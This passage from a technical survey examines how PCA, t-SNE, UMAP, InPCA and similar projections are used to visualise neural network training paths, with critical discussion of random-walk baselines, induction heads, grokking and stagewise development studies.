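This is good evidence that the path was not pure noise, but even a modest difference can equal many standard deviations. In a random walk with equal noise in 16,384 dimensions, the number of entries in one of these matrices, PC1's share has a standard deviation of only about 0.3 percentage points. The paper does not describe how it built its random walks, so it is unclear whether they matched the changing step sizes of real training.

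A very small steady drift is enough to raise PC1's share above the baseline. Over 3,000 steps, a drift of about 1.3% of the noise in each step would raise the share to 68%, and a drift of 3% would raise it to 83%. PCA gives the same result whether the drift comes from learning arithmetic or from something unrelated to the task.

Weight decay is one possible source of unrelated drift. Xu's main settings shrink every weight by 0.1% at each step, in addition to the change from the gradient. If this shrinkage acted alone, about 5.5% of each starting weight would remain after 2,900 steps, and the network would have moved in a straight line towards zero. PC1 would explain 100% of the variance even though the network had learned nothing. In real training the gradient opposes some of this shrinkage, so weight decay may not account for all the drift.

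An earlier paper, Xu's *Low-Dimensional Execution Manifolds in Transformer Learning Dynamics* (2026), studied transformers with only attention layers. Three or four components were usually enough to explain 90% of the variance, compared with six for a long random walk. The directions differed between random starts. When the transformers also had MLP layers, training did not clearly collapse onto three or four dimensions. The result therefore depends on the kind of network, even on similar arithmetic tasks.

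Xu also restricted the gradient to 16 PCA directions from step 500 onwards, and none of the 12 runs grokked. When Xu instead weakened the part of the gradient outside these directions by 75%, grokking came 600 to 800 steps later than usual. These results show that the network needs other directions too. Xu concludes that movement along the PCA directions is necessary, but the experiment preserved that movement.

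Xu's experiment also differs from the retraining by Li, Tan and colleagues, whose 15 directions included all the weights. Xu's 16 directions included only attention weights, so the gradient could no longer train the rest of the network. That was more than half of it, including the layers that take in the numbers and produce the answer.

For comparison, Xu used 16 random directions. Restricting the gradient to these directions also prevented grokking, but weakening the gradient outside them had almost no effect. Xu takes this as evidence that the PCA directions are special. However, 16 random directions contain almost none of the gradient, so weakening the rest is nearly the same as shrinking the whole gradient. The optimizer, AdamW, largely cancels this because it divides each weight's gradient by its typical recent size. Weakening the gradient outside the random directions would therefore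 have had little effect whether or not the PCA directions were special.

The controls for the high PC1 share leave a similar ambiguity. When Xu trained networks without weight decay, PC1's share was still moderately high. But removing weight decay also prevented grokking in almost every run, so this comparison can't separate the effect of weight decay from that of grokking. The two operations that never grokked are a more useful control because their networks were trained with weight decay. Xu reports that PC1's share exceeded the random-walk baseline by more than five standard deviations for all operations. If this includes those two, a network can have a high PC1 share without discovering the rule.

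A better control would keep the network, starting weights, optimizer and weight decay the same but shuffle the answers among the training examples. The network could still memorise them, but it would have no arithmetic rule to learn. If PC1's share stayed at 68–83% over the same number of steps, it would not be evidence of structure tied to the task. If the share fell substantially, the arithmetic would be contributing to the drift, and weight decay alone could not explain the result.

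## Comparing networks by what they compute, 2010–2026

A joint PCA of the weights from several training runs may mostly show differences in how their hidden units are numbered. Researchers can match the units before running PCA, or compare the networks' outputs instead.

### Matching the hidden units first

In *Latent States in Neural Networks*, Guan (2026) tested whether the weights of small classifiers record how their training data changed over time. One set of networks sorted Reddit posts by type of misinformation, and the other predicted star ratings from Yelp reviews. Guan divided the Reddit posts into 35 windows of 60 days and the Yelp reviews into 56 windows of 90 days. Each window had ten networks, trained with different random seeds, for a total of 350 Reddit networks and 560 Yelp networks.

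In a PCA of the raw weights, the networks clustered by seed. Guan then described each hidden unit by its incoming and outgoing weights and reordered the units of each network to match those of an average network as closely as possible. After this reordering, the networks clustered by time window, and the windows formed a path through the plot.

Three components accounted for 11.47% of the variance for Reddit and 11.10% for Yelp. If the networks were scattered at random in so many dimensions, three components would account for far less, about 0.9% for 350 networks and 0.5% for 560. A plot of these components still leaves out almost 90% of the variance.

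To test whether the path reflected the networks' behaviour, Guan divided it into phases and tested every network on data from every other window. Networks scored higher on windows from their own phase, by 0.109 for Reddit and 0.018 for Yelp on a scale from 0 to 1. But dividing the timeline into equal blocks gave gaps of 0.104 and 0.017, so the exact phase boundaries added little. Differences in the mix of labels also predicted the scores better than distances in PCA space did.

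Matching units removes only differences in numbering. Guan notes that ReLU networks with the same outputs can still differ in how their weights are scaled. The same caution applies to *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape* (Yu and Morozov, 2026), which uses kernel PCA to compare the final weights of 48 runs for each of two optimizers. Kernel PCA replaces the dot products in the small matrix with another measure of similarity, here exp(−squared distance/number of weights). The paper reports that the solutions found by a method that uses curvature lie farther apart than those found by stochastic gradient descent. Unless the units are matched first, such distances include differences in numbering.

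Matching is also impossible when two architectures have different kinds of weights. Their outputs on the same images are always comparable.

### Networks as lists of outputs

In *Why Does Unsupervised Pre-training Help Deep Learning?* (2010), Erhan, Bengio and colleagues drew an early map of function space. At the time, deep networks often trained better if each layer first learned to represent the inputs without labels, a step called pretraining. The researchers followed 50 networks with pretraining and 50 without as the networks learned to recognise MNIST digits. They joined each network's outputs on all the test images into one long vector at each checkpoint, then used Isomap and t-SNE to map the vectors in two dimensions.

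Isomap is designed to preserve distances measured along the data. It links each point to its nearest neighbours, finds the shortest route through these links between every pair of points, and places the points so that straight-line distances on the page match the route lengths as well as possible. For example, two points on adjacent turns of a spiral are close in a straight line but far apart along the spiral.

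t-SNE tries to keep neighbours together. *Visualizing Representations*, a blog post on maps of words and networks, calls it the natural tool for that purpose. It works in three steps:

1. For each point i, give every other point j a weight proportional to exp(−d²/(2σᵢ²)), where d is their distance. Choose σᵢ so that each point has about the same effective number of neighbours, a setting called the perplexity.
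2. Place the points on the page, often at random, and give each pair a weight proportional to 1/(1 + r²), where r is their distance on the page.
3. Move the points by gradient descent until the two sets of weights agree as closely as possible.

In both maps, the pretrained networks started and stayed in a different region from the networks without pretraining. In the Isomap map, their region was much smaller. In the t-SNE map, runs of the same kind moved together for about seven epochs, then split into separate paths that did not meet again. Erhan and colleagues took this to suggest that each run entered a different apparent local minimum.

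The separation between the two groups is the safer finding because two very different methods both show it. The strands may come from t-SNE itself. Late in training a network changes slowly, so the nearest neighbours of a checkpoint are the checkpoints just before and after it in the same run. t-SNE keeps these checkpoints together and pushes other runs away, even if every run computes almost the same function. Measuring the distances between the outputs would show whether the strands reflect real differences between runs.

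### A distance between predictions

The choice of distance matters when networks make thousands of predictions. For one image, the overlap between two networks' predictions is Σ√(p(c)q(c)), where p(c) and q(c) are the probabilities they give to class c. It is 1 if the predictions are identical and 0 if they have no class in common. The joint overlap for many images is the product of the overlaps for each image. Two networks with an overlap of 0.99 on each of 50,000 images have a joint overlap of about 10⁻²¹⁸, so a distance based on the joint overlap makes them look completely different. It would do the same for two networks with an overlap of only 0.5 on each image.

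The Bhattacharyya distance avoids this by averaging logarithms over the N images:

d = −(1/N) Σₙ log Σ_c √(pₙ(c)qₙ(c)).

It gives 0.01 for the first pair of networks and 0.69 for the second. Quinn, Clement and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing probabilistic models*, arrived at the same distance, up to a constant factor, with a technique from statistical physics. They used it in a method called intensive principal component analysis (InPCA):

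1. Put the distances between all m networks in an m × m matrix D.
2. Compute W = −LDL/2, where multiplying by L on each side makes the rows and columns average zero.
3. Find the eigenvectors of W and sort them by the size of their eigenvalues, ignoring the sign.
4. Multiply the entries of each eigenvector by √|λ| to get the coordinates.

If D held ordinary squared distances, W would be the small matrix of dot products used in PCA, and the two methods would give the same plot. With Bhattacharyya distances, some eigenvalues of W can be negative.

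For example, three coins might land heads 99%, 50% and 1% of the time. The Bhattacharyya distance is 1.61 between the two biased coins and 0.256 between each of them and the fair coin. InPCA treats these distances as squared lengths, so the lengths are 1.27 and 0.51. The route through the fair coin has length 1.01, which is shorter than the direct route, so the three coins cannot be plotted on a flat page with these lengths.

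InPCA solves this with an axis whose squared length is subtracted. It places the biased coins 1.27 apart on an ordinary axis, with the fair coin halfway between them but shifted by 0.384 along the subtracted axis. The squared distance from the fair coin to either biased coin is then 0.635² − 0.384² = 0.256, as required. *Information geometry for multiparameter models* (2021) calls the two kinds of axis space-like and time-like, by analogy with relativity.

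Dots far apart along a time-like axis may therefore represent nearly identical networks. A reader has to check any apparent closeness or gap in the plot against the distance matrix.

### One map for 151,407 checkpoints

In *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold* (2023), Mao, Griniasty and colleagues applied InPCA to networks trained on CIFAR-10. They used six architectures, with 0.3 million to 43.9 million weights, and varied the optimizer, batch size, weight decay, data augmentation and random seed. After excluding runs that broke down numerically, they had 2,296 training configurations and 151,407 checkpoints. A smaller experiment on ImageNet had three architectures and 792 checkpoints.

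They measured how well the map preserves distances by the explained stress,

1 − √(Σ_left out λ²/Σ_all λ²).

| Predictions | First 3 dimensions | First 50 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, training images | 76% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10, test images | 63% | 95% |
| ImageNet, training images | 84% | 96% |

Two reference points on the map are "ignorance", which gives every class the same probability, and "truth", which gives the correct class a probability of 1. Untrained networks usually start near ignorance. For ten classes, the distance between the two points is ½ log 10, or about 1.15.

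Some networks learn faster than others, so Mao and colleagues compared checkpoints that had made equal progress instead of checkpoints from the same epoch. They measured each checkpoint's progress by finding the nearest point to it on the shortest path from ignorance (every class equally likely) to truth (certainty in the correct class). On that path, every image improves at the same rate, so the correct class is the most likely one at every point after the start. Real networks took a different route, perhaps because they learn easy images first.

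Architecture affected a network's route through training the most, followed by the optimizer and batch size. A large residual network took nearly the same route as a small one but got further along it with the same number of updates. The routes of different architectures were further apart on test images than on training images, but networks of the same architecture tended to make the same mistakes.

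The distance between two configurations at equal progress was typically about 0.1 to 0.15, compared with 1.15 between ignorance and truth. These are squared lengths in the InPCA map. In ordinary length, the gap is 29–36% of the distance from ignorance to truth, so the routes are similar but do not coincide.

The second axis of the CIFAR-10 map is time-like, which can make apparent distances misleading. Some trained networks appear more than 4 units from the truth, although their actual distance from it is below 0.2.

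### What the shared start and end contribute

Mao and colleagues concluded that training explores an "effectively low-dimensional manifold", a surface with few dimensions inside a 450,000-dimensional space. The random-walk baseline is a reason for caution here too, because a single long random walk has an explained stress of 92% in three dimensions. But independent random walks would not share their directions, and with 2,296 of them the first three components would explain only about 0.1% of the variance. The networks must therefore be moving together to some extent.

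Sharing a start and an end is enough to produce much of this effect. Suppose 2,296 networks all move at a steady speed from the same starting point to the same end point, a distance D away. On the way, each one also swings out sideways by D in a direction that no other network uses. In a calculation that is not in the paper, PC1 explains only 14% of the variance but has an explained stress of 88%. The stress formula squares the eigenvalues, so the thousands of small eigenvalues from the separate sideways directions add little.

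The real networks have more in common than those in this example. Mao and colleagues ran ordinary PCA on the predicted probabilities and reported that three components explained 91% of the variance for training images and 86% for test images. The routes are also close to each other at equal progress, which is direct evidence because it doesn't depend on any projection.

To examine the role of the endpoints, they built a new map from only four points: ignorance, truth, an average of the checkpoints early on the route, and an average of those late on it. After they left out checkpoints far from the main group, this map preserved the distances about as well as one built from all the checkpoints. Its three dimensions describe the line from start to end and how the common route leaves and rejoins it.

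In another experiment, they changed the starting point by training networks on randomly labelled CIFAR-10 images, then retraining them with the correct labels. The shortest path from the random labels to the truth stays at least 0.83 from ignorance, but the retrained networks came within 0.1 to 0.5 of ignorance. Most joined the usual route within about three epochs. Three dimensions captured more than 87% of the stress, so the networks could reach a common route without starting near ignorance.

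The results were less clear-cut for artificial data. The map had few dimensions even when the inputs varied equally in every direction, so a low-dimensional map does not always require structure in the inputs. When networks began from more starting points, the first few dimensions accounted for less of the stress. When Mao and colleagues mapped 200 networks at a single moment early in training, the points did not fit into a few dimensions, although the complete training paths did. A few dimensions therefore describe the path the networks share better than the differences between them.

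### A follow-up with linear models

In a sequel, *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks*, Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2025) asked why the route has so few dimensions. Linear models trained on CIFAR-10 can't fit the data perfectly, but they followed routes much like those of deep networks. A map built from the linear models alone preserved the distances between all the models nearly as well as a map built from all of them.

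Linear models allow an exact analysis. At each step, gradient descent with learning rate α multiplies the error along eigenvector i of the inputs' correlation matrix by 1 − αλᵢ, where λᵢ is the corresponding eigenvalue. If the eigenvalues are 1, 0.1 and 0.01 and α is 0.5, then after ten steps 0.1% of the error remains in the first direction, 60% in the second and 95% in the third. The eigenvalues of real images, text and sound also fall steeply, so the weights move mostly in a few directions.

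Mao and colleagues then derived how the number of dimensions depends on this fall, the size of the starting weights and the number of steps. Larger starting weights scatter the models' first predictions and add dimensions. In their calculations, fewer than three dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance whenever the true weights were at least about nine times as large as the starting weights.

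The proofs cover linear models and kernel machines, which are linear after a fixed transformation of the inputs. For deep networks, the argument relies on the resemblance between the maps. The 2025 paper also says the earlier experiments found a high-dimensional map when networks began far from the usual starting point, but the 2023 paper described its maps of such networks as low-dimensional.

Other researchers have adopted the joint map without InPCA. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) runs one ordinary PCA on the outputs that a family of transformers produces during training.

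### Maps of hidden activity

Rauber and colleagues (2017) used t-SNE to map the hidden activity of image networks, with one dot for each image. The classes overlapped before training and formed separate groups afterwards. For photographs of house numbers, many digits had two groups, one for light digits on a dark background and one for dark digits on a light one. The network gave both groups the same label, so its outputs would not have shown the split.

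Rauber and colleagues followed the activity through training with a version of t-SNE that penalises movement of the dots between consecutive maps. Without the penalty, a map could change simply because the algorithm had settled into a different layout, though the penalty may also hide some real movement.

Gigante, Charles and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing the PHATE of Neural Networks*, plotted hidden units instead of images. In their method, M-PHATE, each dot is one unit at one epoch:

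1. Record the unit's activity on a fixed set of inputs and standardise it.
2. Link units of the same epoch that respond similarly, and link each unit to itself at other epochs.
3. Turn the links into probabilities for a random walk from dot to dot, and let it take several steps.
4. Compare the logarithms of the probabilities from each pair of dots, and place dots with similar values close together.

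The random walk in step 3 smooths out chance links and is unrelated to the random-walk baseline. Among networks trained with different kinds of regularization or with scrambled data, those with a wider spread of units tended to have a smaller gap between training and validation loss. The smooth strands in these pictures are weaker evidence, because step 2 links each unit to its own earlier states.

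In *Visualizing Neural Networks with the Grand Tour*, Li, Zhao and Scheidegger (2020) used the Grand Tour, an animation of linear projections, instead of a nonlinear map. For a network with ten outputs, it slowly rotates the ten-dimensional cloud of points and draws the first two coordinates in each frame. The rotation combines turns in all 45 planes formed by pairs of axes, at speeds chosen so that the animation never exactly repeats. Two groups that overlap in one frame separate in another.

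Because each frame is a linear projection, a small change in one image's outputs moves its dot only slightly and leaves the other dots in place. Li, Zhao and Scheidegger used this to watch a digit network suddenly learn to recognise 1s around epoch 14 and 7s around epoch 21. In t-SNE and UMAP maps of the same run, dots from other classes moved as well, which hid the change.

The method works better for ten outputs than for a large hidden layer. A random plane captures on average 20% of the squared distances in ten dimensions but only 0.4% in 512, so most frames would show very little.

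### What t-SNE and UMAP distort

The first step of t-SNE discards the relative sizes of clusters. If one cluster is ten times as wide as another but otherwise identical, t-SNE sets σᵢ ten times as large for its points. Both clusters then have the same ratios d/σᵢ and therefore the same weights, so the plot cannot show which one is wider.

Distances between separate clusters in a t-SNE plot are little more reliable. If σᵢ is 1, a point 10 units away gets a weight of about 10⁻²² relative to one at the same position, and a point 50 units away gets about 10⁻⁵⁴³. Both are effectively zero, so t-SNE can't use the weights to distinguish the nearer cluster from the farther one.

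Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016) demonstrated these effects in *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, using 5,000 steps, a learning rate of 10 and perplexities from 2 to 100:

| Data | What t-SNE drew |
|---|---|
| Two clusters, one ten times as wide as the other | Clusters of about the same size |
| Three clusters of 50 points, with one gap five times another | Roughly correct gaps at perplexity 50, equal gaps at lower values |
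| The same with 200 points in each cluster | Wrong gaps at every perplexity tested |
| 500 random points in 100 dimensions | Distinct clumps at perplexity 2 |

Cluster size explains the second and third rows. At a perplexity of 50, a point in a cluster of 50 has too few neighbours in its own cluster, so σᵢ grows until it reaches points in other clusters. A point in a cluster of 200 has enough neighbours in its own cluster.

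The clumps in the last row are not in the data. In 100 dimensions, random points are all about equally far apart, and a point's nearest neighbour is only about a fifth closer than the average point. But a perplexity of 2 gives nearly all the weight to its closest few neighbours.

Like t-SNE, UMAP starts with each point's neighbours. It subtracts the distance to the nearest neighbour from the point's distances to its other neighbours, rescales the results and converts them into links. It then pulls linked dots together and pushes random pairs apart. The subtraction and rescaling discard cluster size, much as t-SNE does. Coenen and Pearce gave the same three warnings in *Understanding UMAP* (2019): cluster sizes mean nothing, distances between clusters may mean nothing, and random noise can form clumps when the number of neighbours is small.

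Low-dimensional plots can also distort training paths. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) maps checkpoints of Pythia, a family of language models, by the probabilities they assign to texts. The t-SNE paths looked continuous in three dimensions. The paper attributes apparent breaks to the limits of low-dimensional plots rather than to sudden changes in the models.

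The sharpest dispute over these maps has been in biology, where researchers use them to display the gene activity of single cells. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, fitted such data to arbitrary shapes, including an elephant, and reported that the results preserved some properties of the data just as well as t-SNE and UMAP did. Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024) replied in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room* that those properties were not the ones the maps are meant to preserve. In their tests, t-SNE and UMAP did far better than the elephant at keeping neighbouring cells, and cells of the same type, together.

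Some of the distortion also comes from the starting layout. Kobak and Linderman (2021), in *Initialization is critical for preserving global data structure in both t-SNE and UMAP*, mapped points from a slightly noisy circle. t-SNE and UMAP both tangled the circle when they started from a random layout. Both recovered it when t-SNE started from the first two principal components and UMAP from its usual layout based on the neighbour graph.

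## Principal components of a language model's behaviour during training

A language model predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Its loss at each token depends on the probability it gave to the token that came next. Researchers usually track the average loss over many tokens, which can fall smoothly while the model improves at some tokens and gets worse at others. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, instead applied PCA to the losses on individual tokens. They trace the idea to Erhan and colleagues, who had mapped image networks by their outputs.

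### From losses to a path

1. Choose a fixed set of texts and one token in each. Olsson and colleagues used 10,000 tokens.
2. Run every checkpoint on these texts and record its loss at each chosen token, which gives one list of 10,000 numbers per checkpoint.
3. Stack the lists as the rows of a matrix. Several models can share the matrix, because each column refers to the same token for all of them.
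4. Apply PCA, plot the first two scores and join each model's checkpoints in order.
5. Look for turns in the path and compare their timing with something measured separately.

In step 2, one can also record the model's outputs, usually its logits, the raw scores it converts into probabilities. These can show the model moving probability from one wrong token to another, which the losses don't reflect because they depend only on the probability of the correct token.

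### A model that learns one half first

*How to visualize training dynamics in neural networks* (2025), a blog post by Hu, Jain, Chaulagain and Saphra for the machine learning conference ICLR, describes a hypothetical model that learns half of its data and then the other half. Suppose there are four inputs, two in group A and two in group B, and the loss on each starts at 1.

| Checkpoint | Loss on each A input | Loss on each B input | Average loss | PC1 score | PC2 score |
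|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.6 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0.4 |

The path runs straight to the third checkpoint, turns 90 degrees and runs straight again. PC1 explains 78% of the variance and follows the total loss, while PC2 explains the other 22% and follows the difference between the groups. The average loss falls at a constant rate, so it does not show the change.

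Plotting one curve for each group would show the same thing more plainly, but it requires knowing the groups first. PCA can find the groups. The entries of PC2 are ½ for both A inputs and −½ for both B inputs, so sorting the inputs by these entries separates the two groups.

With many evenly spaced checkpoints, the first two components' shares of the variance approach 80% and 20%. A random walk has the same four-to-one ratio, and both paths turn in the middle. However, the random walk has a rounded bend and leaves 24% of its variance for later components, while this path has a sharp corner and leaves none. Noise in real training would blur both differences.

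### The turn in models up to 13 billion weights

Olsson and colleagues studied in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier parts of a text to predict later ones without changing its weights. They suspected that much of it came from induction heads, a kind of attention head. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in the text. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. If "Mrs Dursley" has already appeared, for example, the head predicts "Dursley" after the next "Mrs".

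"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. The gap grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 in a narrow window, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. In the same window, induction heads formed and the model's path in the PCA plot turned abruptly.

For the larger models, which had between 13 million and 13 billion weights, the timing of the turn is weak evidence. Olsson and colleagues had only 14 or 15 snapshots of each model, most taken after twice as many training steps as the one before. In most of these models the middle snapshot falls at about 4.3 billion tokens, inside the window. A random walk that took one step of equal size between snapshots would also turn there. Olsson and colleagues warn that coinciding events are less surprising with so few points in time.

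The small models, with one to six layers, had 200 evenly spaced snapshots. The one-layer model served as a control because induction heads need two layers working together. Its path did not turn, although it had trained on the same tokens in the same order as the others. When Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that a single layer could form induction heads, in-context learning appeared in one-layer models and came earlier in two-layer ones.

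Much of this is visible without PCA. The change also appears in the gap in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, and in the losses at single tokens. In the opening of a Harry Potter book, the loss on the last piece of "The Dursleys" fell sharply during the window because the name had appeared before. The loss on the first "Mrs Potter" rose because the model now expected "Dursley". The forum post *Policy Trajectory Visualization* passes on a similar suggestion, to plot a model's logits for a few chosen sentences over training and compare them with the loss curve. PCA let Olsson and colleagues see that this change was the main departure from the path the models otherwise shared, which a curve for one chosen token can't show.

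### Stages in two small transformers

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*, used PCA to look for stages of training. One of their two transformers was a language model with two layers of attention heads and 3.36 million weights. They trained it for 50,000 steps and recorded its logits at 10,000 tokens for the PCA.

The other model had 51,717 weights and learned linear regression in context. Each of its training sequences contained eight pairs of an input x and an answer y, all produced by the same hidden linear rule plus noise. The model had to predict each y from the pairs before it. Hoogland and colleagues trained it for 500,000 steps and recorded its outputs on 1,024 sequences at 5,000 checkpoints. They also saved 5,000 checkpoints of the language model, but used only every tenth in most of their analysis.

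They kept three components for each model:

| Path | PC1 | PC2 | PC3 | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 56% | 15% | 7% | 78% |
| Regression model | 65% | 8% | 5% | 78% |
| Random walk, mean subtracted | 61% | 15% | 7% | 83% |

The language model's shares of variance are close to those of a random walk, so they aren't evidence that its behaviour changed in only a few ways. Hoogland and colleagues knew of this problem and plotted the scores beside those of a simulated random walk. They called the looping curves "the null hypothesis" and noted that the models' scores resembled the random walk's waves only in some parts of training.

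They therefore required more than a turn in one plot. At each moment in training, they drew the circle that best fit the curve there. If the path seems to orbit a fixed point for a while, neighbouring circles nearly coincide. When this happened in all three plots at once (or the curve came to a sharp point), and the circles' centres matched a single point in three dimensions, they called it a form.

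They also checked that, at the time of each form, every component's score was either at a turning point or close to the centre's coordinate. A calculation not in the paper shows that the midpoint of a random walk passes this check. PC2 is at its turning point there, and PC1 and PC3 are both zero, which matches their coordinates at the centres of the circles in the two plots that include PC2. The midpoint doesn't count as a form only because the path is momentarily straight in the plot of PC1 against PC3.

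### Stages without PCA

Hoogland and colleagues compared the forms with the local learning coefficient, which comes from a branch of statistics called singular learning theory. The coefficient measures how tightly the loss constrains the weights near a checkpoint. For L = w₁² + w₂² + w₃², each weight contributes ½, so the coefficient is 1.5. If w₃ has no effect on the loss, the coefficient is 1. Replacing w₁² with 100w₁² makes the basin narrower but leaves the coefficient unchanged. For this reason, Hoogland and colleagues advise against describing the coefficient as "basin broadness", as the forum summary *Stagewise development in neural networks* does.

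They estimated the coefficient by moving the weights in random steps near the checkpoint, with a pull towards low loss, and measuring how far the average loss rose. A small rise means a low coefficient. They then smoothed the curve of estimates over training and placed a boundary between stages wherever the curve levelled off.

| Model | Boundary from the coefficient (step) | PCA form (step) | What the model learned before the boundary |
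|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 900 | None | Which token tends to follow which |
| Language | 6,500 | 7,000 | Common sequences of several tokens |
| Language | 8,500 | None | Heads that attend to the previous token, which induction heads rely on |
| Language | 17,000 | 17,700 | Induction heads |
| Regression | 1,000 | 2,500 | To predict zero, the best guess without examples |
| Regression | 40,000 | 34,500 | To use the examples |
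| Regression | 126,000 | 106,100 | To do better on typical inputs and worse on extreme ones |
| Regression | 320,000 | None nearby | More of the same |

PCA supported five of the eight stage boundaries. It also showed a form at step 168,900 of the regression run, which Hoogland and colleagues took as a possible division within a stage. They counted a form as support if it came "near" the end of a stage, but some matches are loose, with gaps of 5,500 and 19,900 steps.

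The coefficient is also an imperfect standard, because its theory applies at a local minimum and most checkpoints aren't at one. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that their use of it goes beyond what the theory justifies, and that the boundaries depend on the smoothing and on how flat the curve must be. Estimating the coefficient for the language model also took about 200 GPU hours, compared with about six to train the model.

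Hoogland and colleagues filled in the last column of the table without either method, by comparing the model's predictions with actual token frequencies, testing it on common sequences and measuring where its heads attended. Someone who already knew what to measure could have seen the same changes by plotting these measurements, without PCA.

PCA suggested some subsets that nobody had chosen. The centre of a form is a list of logits, one for each of the 10,000 tokens, so one can read the texts where its values are most extreme. For the form at step 7,000, the highest values were mostly at places where a new word came next. For the form at step 17,700, both the highest and the lowest values were often at places where the text was repeating an earlier pair of tokens, the kind of repetition that an induction head predicts.

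The first PCA turn also changed from a sharp point in the plots by Olsson and colleagues to a smooth bend when more checkpoints were used. A corner in a path may therefore only mean that the checkpoints were far apart.

*Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a later version of the paper, defines the stages by the coefficient alone. Its outline of the method no longer includes PCA, and it cites Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein on how hard it is to study loss surfaces with such tools.

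### Twenty-four runs on the same axes

*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* uses PCA to compare training runs that differ only in how many hidden rules were available. In each run, a transformer with 2.65 million weights learned regression in context, starting from the same initial weights. All but one run drew the hidden rules from a fixed list, which ranged in length from one rule to 32,768. The remaining run had an unlimited supply.

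A model can solve this problem in two ways. It can memorise the list of rules and weigh each rule by how well it fits the examples so far, or it can use ridge regression, which fits a new rule to the examples while penalising large coefficients. Ridge regression also works for rules that are not on the list. Memorising gives a lower loss on the training rules, but the advantage shrinks as the list grows.

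The researchers recorded 16 predictions for each of 512 sequences, all produced by a rule that was on every list. The joint matrix had 52,872 rows, one for each of the 2,203 checkpoints in each of the 24 runs, and 8,192 columns, one for each prediction. They also computed what a perfect memoriser and perfect ridge regression would predict for the same sequences, and projected these predictions onto the plane after the PCA. The plot therefore shows how each run moved relative to both solutions, on axes computed only from the transformers' predictions.

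Runs with up to 128 rules ended near the memorising solution, and those with 362 or more ended near ridge regression. With only a few rules, the path went straight to the memorising solution. With 16 to 128, it first bent towards ridge regression and then turned away.

In these runs, the loss on new rules fell at first and then rose again. It was lowest at step 2,570 with 16 rules, 9,200 with 64 and 14,700 with 128, and PC2 turned at about the same steps. Random walks of equal length would not show this pattern, because changing the data would not move their turn. The paper cites the random-walk results and relies on the turns only because the loss on new rules agrees with them.

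The two plotted components explain 27.5% of the variance, compared with about 7% expected for 24 independent random walks from one starting point. (The 7% figure assumes evenly spaced checkpoints and is not in the paper.) The runs therefore shared directions, which is unsurprising, since they all learned to predict the same sequences. The usual baseline of 76% is for a single random walk and does not apply to a joint PCA.

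The researchers combined evenly spaced checkpoints with others concentrated early in training. The curves were similar when they used only the early-weighted set, but noticeably different when they used only the evenly spaced one.

Panwar and colleagues had already discovered the detour in 2024 from the loss on new rules. The joint PCA showed that the models' answers also changed on sequences from their own training distribution. One of its main axes matched the difference between the two solutions, even though nobody had specified them. The researchers also measured each model's distance from both solutions directly, which is better once the solutions are known because it doesn't depend on a plane that omits 72.5% of the variance.

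### Modular addition and a hidden Markov model

The ICLR blog post applies the method to grokking. A one-layer transformer learned addition modulo 113 by training for 500 epochs on 80% of the possible sums. Hu and colleagues recorded the losses on a fixed part of the remaining sums at each checkpoint, then ran PCA on these losses. The path changed direction just as the validation loss (the average loss on sums outside the training data) dropped to zero. Hu and colleagues did not compare the path with a random walk.

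This agreement is weaker support than it appears because the two measurements are hardly independent. The average of the recorded losses estimates the validation loss, so when the losses all fall together, the path must move in the direction that lowers the average. An ordinary validation curve would have shown the same event. PCA could have added something by revealing which sums the network learned first, as in the example with two groups, but the post does not examine the components' entries.

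Its other analysis uses the weights instead of losses. Hu and colleagues reduced the weights at each checkpoint to a few statistics, such as their average size and variance, and fitted a hidden Markov model to the sequence. Such a model assumes that training is always in one of a few hidden states, each with its own typical statistics and its own probabilities of moving to each of the others. The fitted model assigns every checkpoint to a state.

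The hidden Markov model divided training into three phases, which roughly matched memorising the training sums, learning the general rule and settling down. These phases are more independent evidence of a change than the PCA path, because the weight statistics contain no information about which answers were right. But a hidden Markov model can also divide a gradual change into separate states, so the phases don't show that the weights changed abruptly.

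Many summary statistics, including the average size of the weights, stay the same when hidden units swap places, so researchers can compare different runs without matching their units first. This is a better reason to use summary statistics than the reason given in the post, which is that weights usually have too many dimensions for PCA. Computing PCA from the small matrix of dot products avoids that problem.

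## Whether the largest components show what a network uses

Elman's network represented nested clauses in the eleventh principal component of its hidden activity, but most plots of hidden activity show only the first two or three. People who treat these plots as pictures of what a network computes are assuming that directions with more variance matter more to the output.

The first principal component (PC1) can have no effect on a network's output, as an example with two hidden units shows. Suppose unit A is either 0.1 or 0.9, unit B is either 0.45 or 0.55, and all four combinations are equally common. The output unit is a sigmoid with a weight of 0 from A, a weight of 100 from B and a bias of −50. Its output is 0.993 when B is 0.55 and 0.007 when B is 0.45. The variances of A and B are 0.16 and 0.0025, so PC1 is unit A, with 98.5% of the variance, and a plot of it would show two clusters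 unrelated to the output. Fixing A at its average changes no output, but fixing B at its average makes every output 0.5.

Sanger's weighting by outgoing connections would reveal this, since A's contribution is zero. But the method works only when a single layer of weights connects the hidden units to the output. In a language model, dozens of layers may follow, so no single weight measures the importance of a direction.

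### An easy feature and a hard one

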